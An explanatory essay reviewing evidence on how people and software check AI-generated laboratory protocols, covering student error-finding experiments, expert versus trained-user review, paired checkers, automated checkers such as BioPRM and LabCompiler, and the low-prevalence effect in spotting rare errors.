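Studies with comparison groups usually measure something other than students' ability to find errors. *Leveraging generative artificial intelligence for simulation-based physics experiments* (Ben-Zion, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared three versions of a laboratory on electric potentials for life science students. One group used real equipment, another used a ready-made simulation, and a third had AI build a simulation, which they then refined and checked. Both simulation groups did better than the equipment group on a test of concepts. Because the ready-made simulation had the same advantage,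 the result is not evidence that checking AI's work helped. The test also did not ask students to find errors.

The wider literature has the same gap. In the systematic review *How Does Generative AI Support Inquiry-Based Learning?*, 19 of the 33 studies with positive results had a comparison condition. Twenty-one of the reviewed studies reported inaccurate AI output, including vague or incorrect laboratory methods, while 23 reported no challenges. Some of those 23 may have used accurate chatbots, but others may not have looked for errors.

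No published study appears to have taught students to check AI-generated protocols and then compared their performance on new ones with that of a control group. The physics study in which groups practiced criticizing an AI solution and then found more flaws in a new one came fairly close, but it was small and exploratory. *Telling Students to Evaluate Does Not Make It Happen* (Fan and Chang, 2026) describes a much larger experiment, but the students were majoring in e-commerce and writing reports.

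Researchers randomly assigned 744 undergraduates at a Chinese university to four groups, which each wrote four reports. In the first group, AI wrote the draft and the student evaluated and revised it. In the second, the student wrote the draft and AI gave feedback. In the third, AI revised the student's draft and the student accepted or rejected each change, giving a reason. The fourth group worked without AI. Afterward, 639 of the students took a test without AI that included finding 12 planted errors in a new AI-generated report. The errors were false or misused references, faulty logic and conclusions that didn't match the evidence. Students had to explain each error to get credit.

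Students who had practiced evaluating whole AI drafts caught 61% of the errors, compared with 51% in the group without AI. That is about 1.2 more errors out of 12, though they still missed between four and five. Fan and Chang adjusted for false alarms, so the gain was not just a result of flagging more passages. The two groups whose own drafts went to AI for feedback or revision did about as well as the group without AI, at 53% and 51%.

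If the same holds in laboratories, it matters whether the student or the chatbot does the checking. A student who writes a protocol and asks a chatbot to check it may end up with a better protocol but gets little practice in finding errors. Accepting or rejecting a chatbot's edits does not seem to be enough either, perhaps because the edits already mark where to look. The Texas and McMaster exercises, in which students judge a complete piece of AI output, are closer to the arrangement that worked.

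Students given such an exercise may not do it themselves. In the group that evaluated AI drafts, students could consult the chatbot, and on average 28% of their prompts asked it to make a judgment for them. Students who had said at the start that they tended to leave their thinking to AI did this more often, and across all four groups such students caught fewer errors. McMaster's take-home assignments could have the same problem, which is a good reason to have students do at least some of the checking in class.

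The experiment also shows why satisfaction surveys are weak evidence. Students' satisfaction with their own work was almost completely unrelated to the share of errors they caught (a correlation of 0.015), so an instructor could not tell from students' preferences which exercise taught them to check.

A laboratory version might have a smaller effect. None of the planted errors required hands-on experience to find, so this kind of practice might help a student question the 8.3 mL of acid but not the 30-minute wait. The test also came immediately after the last report. The journal reviewers trained to find errors also did better at first, but their advantage was gone about six months later.

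## Matching the checker to the protocol

The skill someone needs to rely safely on an AI-generated protocol depends on which errors it might contain. Safety specialists tend to want an expert to review every procedure. Others would accept a trained user, and a checklist could help that user with routine work. Researchers are also trying to automate part of the checking. Still others argue that experts overestimate how well they can judge AI's influence on them. Each view fits some errors better than others, and nobody appears to have compared them directly on AI-generated protocols.

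### Requiring an expert

In the University of Cambridge's *Why AI can’t write risk assessments (and why humans still matter)* (2025), departmental safety manager Jessica Fitzgibbon argues for human expertise. Her colleagues asked ChatGPT, without other context, for a risk assessment of a simple experiment with hydrochloric acid, and it wrote one for a secondary school. Fitzgibbon objects that a risk assessment has to be specific, and that a model can't describe research nobody has done.

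Fitzgibbon is right that new research is hard to check. There may be no manual or earlier run to compare the protocol with, so the checker needs experience of similar work. The example is weaker than the argument, because anyone in the department could have seen that the document was for a school, and a request that described the laboratory would probably have produced something more relevant.

Existing safety rules also call for expertise. The University of Bath's *Using hazardous substances safely*, which isn't about AI, requires a "competent person" with adequate knowledge, training and expertise to complete the risk assessment. Guidance on AI tends to be vaguer about who should check. In March 2026, the University of Edinburgh warned that AI-designed experiments may lack safety considerations and could injure researchers. It called for human oversight but didn't specify how much laboratory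 experience the human needs.

No professional society appears to have published formal guidance on AI-written laboratory procedures. Members of the American Chemical Society's Division of Chemical Health and Safety have discussed them on its mailing list since ChatGPT's first weeks. In *ChatGPT and Chemical Safety*, Stuart (2022) did not expect a professional-level risk assessment from a chatbot and believed that professional judgment would always be necessary, but he thought a well-informed chatbot could help bench scientists and safety staff find a common language. The division was evidently still collecting experience in 2026, when an organizer asked members who were using AI to build operating procedures to submit talks for the fall meeting (*Here is your Opportunity to Present!!!*).

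### Accepting a trained user

Washington University in St. Louis' *Standard Operating Procedures (SOPs)* comes closest to accepting a trained user as the checker. It tells laboratories to write their own safety procedures, even when they use published methods, and to have them reviewed and approved by at least one member who is experienced with the process. An experienced technician or graduate student could meet that standard, but a professor who had never done the procedure could not.

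Someone experienced with the process counts as an expert here, so the first two positions differ less than they seem to. The April 2026 rules at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, allow a similar division of labor, in which a principal investigator may have someone else help develop procedures but remains responsible for them (UMBC, 2026). The rules don't mention AI, but a student could presumably check a chatbot's draft while the investigator remains responsible for it.

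A checklist could help a less experienced user with routine work. Its steps might include recalculating every amount, reading the safety data sheet for each chemical, and comparing the procedure with a trusted version. It could also include checking whether each vial needs heating, stirring or a cap, which might have helped the robot expert who overlooked stir rates. Reidy, a safety specialist at Stanford University, wrote in a personal message to the chemists' mailing list that he treats AI like Wikipedia, as a starting point, and verifies everything independently.

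The checklist has to make people do something other than read. *Proceed with Caution* (2026), a Michigan Tech presentation for safety staff, warns that overstretched reviewers "edit for style" instead of checking the physical steps. It gives no evidence for this, but the claim is consistent with the high ratings that psychologists gave to experiments with visible faults. According to the same presentation, drafting and formatting a document takes 12 to 15 days by hand and one day with AI. A laboratory could spend one of the saved days on checking and still finish much sooner.

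A checklist can remind someone to question a waiting time, but it can't supply the right one unless an experienced person has already written it down. No published study appears to have tested whether trainees with a checklist can match experts at catching errors in AI-generated protocols.

### Which errors need which knowledge

In the table below, D marks entries based at least partly on data from people, and J marks entries based on judgment.

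| Error | Knowledge needed | Does looking it up suffice? | Harm if missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Units and dilution calculations (J) | Usually, with a recalculation (J) | Often a failed run; possible injury if the substance is toxic or reactive (J) |
| Omitted step | Experience of the procedure, which may not be enough (D) | Often, if a reliable written version exists (J) | Failed run or misleading result (J) |
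| Wrong reagent | What each reagent does in this experiment (J) | Not reliably for beginners (D) | Repeated failures (D); possible dangerous reaction (J) |
| Missing hazard control | Safety training (J) | Usually for well-known hazards, if the checker thinks to look (J) | Injury, fire or exposure (J) |
| Subtle setting | Experience of this particular method, which may not be enough (D) | Often not, because the answer may be unwritten (J) | Plausible but wrong result (J) |

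Some entries marked D are better supported than others. The entry for omitted steps comes from a single robot expert. The entry for wrong reagents is based on the eight-week trial, in which many beginners ordered the wrong DNA even though they could search the internet. The entry for subtle settings is based on troubleshooting tests in which scientists with doctorates often failed to explain what had gone wrong.

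No comparable data exist on how often people notice a missing hazard control in a protocol, although it may be the most dangerous omission. Zhou and colleagues wrote 765 multiple-choice questions in line with US workplace safety rules, which suggests that much of this knowledge is already written down. A student who looks up every chemical could catch many missing warnings. A hazard that arises only from combining two steps is harder to look up, and a mistake could injure someone on the first run. An experienced person should therefore check any new procedure that involves serious hazards.

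For a routine buffer (a solution that keeps acidity steady), most of the plausible errors are in the amounts, and a trained student can check those. An unfamiliar enzyme assay needs a checker who has run it. If nobody in the laboratory has, calling a group that has is much better than asking a senior scientist from another field.

### Whether expertise gives false assurance

In *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence*, Requarth (2026) argues that scientists should distrust their own confidence. He describes a senior neuroscientist who uses AI feedback on grant proposals and feels sure it doesn't affect her thinking. He compares her with real estate agents in an experiment that manipulated the listed prices of houses. The prices swayed the agents' valuations as much as they swayed undergraduates', but the students admitted the influence and most of the agents denied it.

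He also cites a study of 50 professional mammogram readers in which the six most skilled became significantly worse at finding difficult cancers when they used detection software. This result can be consistent with the experiment in which very experienced radiologists resisted wrong AI suggestions best, because an expert may be better than a beginner at rejecting bad advice and still do worse with a tool than without it.

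Requarth accepts that an expert can presumably spot a wrong suggestion. He is more concerned that AI changes which questions people think are worth asking, even if they reject every suggestion. A chemist, for example, might correct each faulty step in a chatbot's enzyme assay and never ask whether a different assay would answer the question better. Requarth acknowledges that nobody has tracked whether this shift happens to scientists using AI in their own field.

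His argument is therefore a good reason not to accept an expert's confidence as evidence that a protocol is right. It gives little reason to prefer a novice, since novices can be overconfident too and the medical experiments suggest that experience usually helps.

### Two checkers and shared blind spots

A laboratory can have a second person check the protocol. Suppose one checker catches 60% of errors and the other 70%. If their misses are independent, the share that both miss is

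0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12

or 12%. But suppose 20% of the errors are unwritten settings that neither checker knows. To catch 60% and 70% of all errors, the checkers must catch 75% and 87.5% of the remaining ones. They then miss 0.25 × 0.125, or about 3%, of those. Adding the 20% that neither can see gives a combined miss rate of 22.5%. In the worst case, the first checker misses everything the second does, and the pair misses 30%, no better than the second checker alone.

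Two checkers with different strengths can together miss fewer than 12% of errors. Suppose half the errors are in the arithmetic and half require hands-on experience to catch. One checker catches 95% of the arithmetic errors and 25% of the others, which averages to 60%. The other catches 50% and 90%, which averages to 70%. If their misses are independent within each kind of error, together they miss only 5% of all errors. Each checker still catches the same overall share of errors as before, so a laboratory that chose checkers by that share alone would overlook the advantage of pairing, say, a careful statistician with a technician who knows the assay.

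Experiments on visual search suggest that some errors are persistently hard to find. *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* describes an experiment in which people saw the same displays twice. They missed the target both times on 4.8% of displays when all the targets were easy to see, about what chance would predict, and on 17.8% when some were hard to see. *Errors in visual search* similarly found that misses were almost entirely random for clear targets but more consistent for faint ones.

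These were repeat searches for visible objects, so they don't show how often two scientists would miss the same error in a protocol. They do suggest that rereading is more useful for finding slips than for finding errors the reader can hardly see. A tired student who overlooks a wrong volume may notice it in the morning, but a wrong waiting time will still look normal to a student who doesn't know the right one.

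The combined miss rates assume that the laboratory investigates every possible error that either checker flags. Following up every flag also means more false alarms. If each checker independently flags 10% of sound protocols by mistake, the pair flags 19% of them. Someone then has to decide which flags are right, and that may take more knowledge than raising them did.

### What software can check

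BioPRM, an automated protocol checker from October 2026, shows what such tools can now do and why someone still has to judge the results. Shao and colleagues first trained a small language model on about 22,400 protocols, roughly half of them faulty. They then trained it on pairs of protocols, one sound and one faulty, that differed in a single detail. Given the experiment's goal and the whole protocol, BioPRM estimates the probability that each step is wrong and the probability that the protocol contains an error. It also picks the most likely type of error.

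General-purpose models did much worse at telling sound protocols from faulty ones. OpenAI's GPT-6-luna flagged 75.2% of the faulty protocols but also 42.8% of the sound ones. If π is the share of protocols that are faulty, h the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate, then the share of flags that are right is

πh ÷ (πh + (1 − π)f)

If 10 protocols in 100 are faulty, GPT-6-luna would flag 7.5 of them on average, along with 38.5 of the 90 sound ones. Only about one flag in six would be correct. The table below gives the same calculation for four of the checkers.

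| Checker | Faulty protocols flagged | Sound protocols flagged | Flags per 100 protocols | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-luna | 75.2% | 42.8% | 46 | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75.5% | 50.0% | 53 | 14% |
| Qwen3.8-flash-next | 50.6% | 9.5% | 14 | 37% |
| BioPRM | 79.6% | 9.4% | 16 | 49% |

The comparison between models may be slightly unfair, because Shao and colleagues may have tested GPT-6-luna on only part of the test set. Its published accuracy and precision fit a set in which about 43% of the protocols were faulty, while the full set was 49% faulty. Testing on a subset wouldn't explain most of the gap in false alarms.

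Even with BioPRM, about half the flags would be false and two of the ten faulty protocols would get no flag. Shao and colleagues chose its thresholds using data in which nearly half the protocols were faulty. A laboratory with fewer faulty protocols might prefer a stricter threshold, but would then miss more errors.

The software could still help someone decide what to read first. Of the 84 or so protocols that BioPRM didn't flag, about 2.4% would be faulty, compared with 10% before screening. That rate may be acceptable for cheap, harmless experiments, but not if one of the remaining faults could cause a fire.

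Real protocols may also be harder to check than those in the test set. None of the test protocols had more than seven steps, while four of the five reference protocols in the robot study had at least 11. The test errors were also planted with the help of language models. BioPRM was best at identifying inappropriate operations and weaker on wrong settings and unmet prerequisites, which often take laboratory experience to judge. Shao and colleagues say that its scores do not replace expert review.

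LabCompiler, the system Li and colleagues built, also tries to repair the errors it finds. It proposes a small change, checks whether the change fixes the problem without altering sound steps, and tries again if necessary. After 12 unsuccessful rounds, it marks the protocol as unresolved. If the repair succeeds, it translates the protocol into standard laboratory actions and assigns them to machines or people.

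The best version was trained on 400 examples of faulty protocols and their corrections. Li and colleagues scored how well it identified and corrected errors, as they had for the general-purpose models.

| Error | Type named correctly | Repair score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted step | 93.8% | 44.4 |
| Ambiguous instruction | 64.2% | 35.3 |
| Wrong setting or reagent | 85.6% | 63.9 |
| Contradiction between steps | 66.8% | 72.4 |
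| Natural errors by student teams | 76.8% | 55.5 |

LabCompiler repaired contradictions better than other types of error, perhaps because another part of the protocol often contains the information needed to resolve them. Like the general-purpose models, it was much better at recognizing that a step was missing than at restoring it. Every test protocol contained an error, so the scores don't measure how often LabCompiler would introduce errors into a correct one.

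People still have to clarify instructions such as "add an appropriate amount of buffer" when the protocol doesn't give enough information to determine the amount. They also have to handle unresolved protocols and do work that machines can't. Answering the system's questions may take as much knowledge as checking the protocol. In the robot study, non-specialists' answers made some protocols worse.

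The term "verified" could mislead LabCompiler users because it means that a protocol has passed the system's own checks. Li and colleagues explain that this does not prove the science is correct, and they did not test the repaired protocols in a laboratory. Automated checks can take over some of the work of finding and correcting errors, particularly inconsistencies within the text, but the evidence doesn't support using them as the only check.

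### When errors become rare

As chatbots improve, people will read more sound protocols for each faulty one, which may make them worse at finding errors. Psychologists call the tendency to miss rare targets the low-prevalence effect.

The best-known early experiment, by Wolfe and colleagues in 2005, used an artificial baggage-screening task. According to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, participants missed 7% of targets when a target was present half the time, 16% when one was present 10% of the time, and 30% when one was present 1% of the time.

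Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, found a similar pattern among experts doing their real job. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. About 1% of the mammograms they read in that period showed cancer. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the group had missed in the clinic.

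The radiologists knew that the later session was an experiment, so the difference might not be due to prevalence alone. Evans and colleagues thought this was unlikely to explain the result, since the radiologists should have been more motivated when the patients seemed real. The false alarm rate was also slightly lower in the clinic, at 20% against 27%. That gap could be due to chance, but it fits the idea that people want stronger evidence before reporting something they rarely see. Attention may matter too. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching for common or rare targets and attributed most misses of rare targets to wandering attention.

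When errors are rarer, checkers miss fewer faulty protocols in total, even though they miss a larger share of them. If Wolfe's miss rates applied to 1,000 protocols, checkers would miss 35 faulty ones when half were faulty, 16 when 10% were faulty, and three when 1% were faulty. But in that last case they would read 1,000 protocols to catch seven faulty ones. A laboratory might reasonably decide to stop checking every protocol, but it should keep checking those in which one missed error could injure someone.

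People may also adjust their vigilance separately for each kind of error, depending on how often they see it. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Similarly, a checker who often finds wrong volumes could stay alert to those but overlook a missing hazard control, because chatbots rarely leave one out.

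Adding people doesn't always solve the problem. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzes an experiment in which students classified images of blood cells as cancerous or not. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, individual students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones on average. Taking the majority verdict of seven students raised the miss rate.

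Epping and colleagues attribute this to biases that the students shared, but majority voting can fail even when people judge independently. If three independent checkers each have a chance p of spotting an error, the chance that at least two spot it is p³ + 3p²(1 − p), which is only 0.484 when p is 0.489. A laboratory should therefore not require a majority before investigating a possible error. If one flag were enough, the same three checkers would miss about 13% of errors, though they would also raise more false alarms.

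Training people on more frequent errors may help, but the evidence is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to stop people from missing rare targets, including having two people search together. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find more of the rare ones, and the bursts also increased false alarms. In a field experiment by Epping and colleagues on a medical labeling platform, 20% of the images people had to label showed cancerous cells. People missed fewer of these cells when they appeared in half of the practice images, which came with feedback, than when they appeared in 20%. However, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases into breast screening did not help readers find more cancers than having two people read each image did.

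All of this research used images, and nobody appears to have tested whether the effect applies to people reading protocols. The effect may be weaker for checks that don't depend on noticing something odd. A student who has to recalculate every volume will get the right answer for the acid whether or not errors are common. For errors that a calculation can't expose, a laboratory could give its checkers regular practice on protocols with planted errors and tell them afterward what they missed, but it would need to keep those protocols away from the bench.
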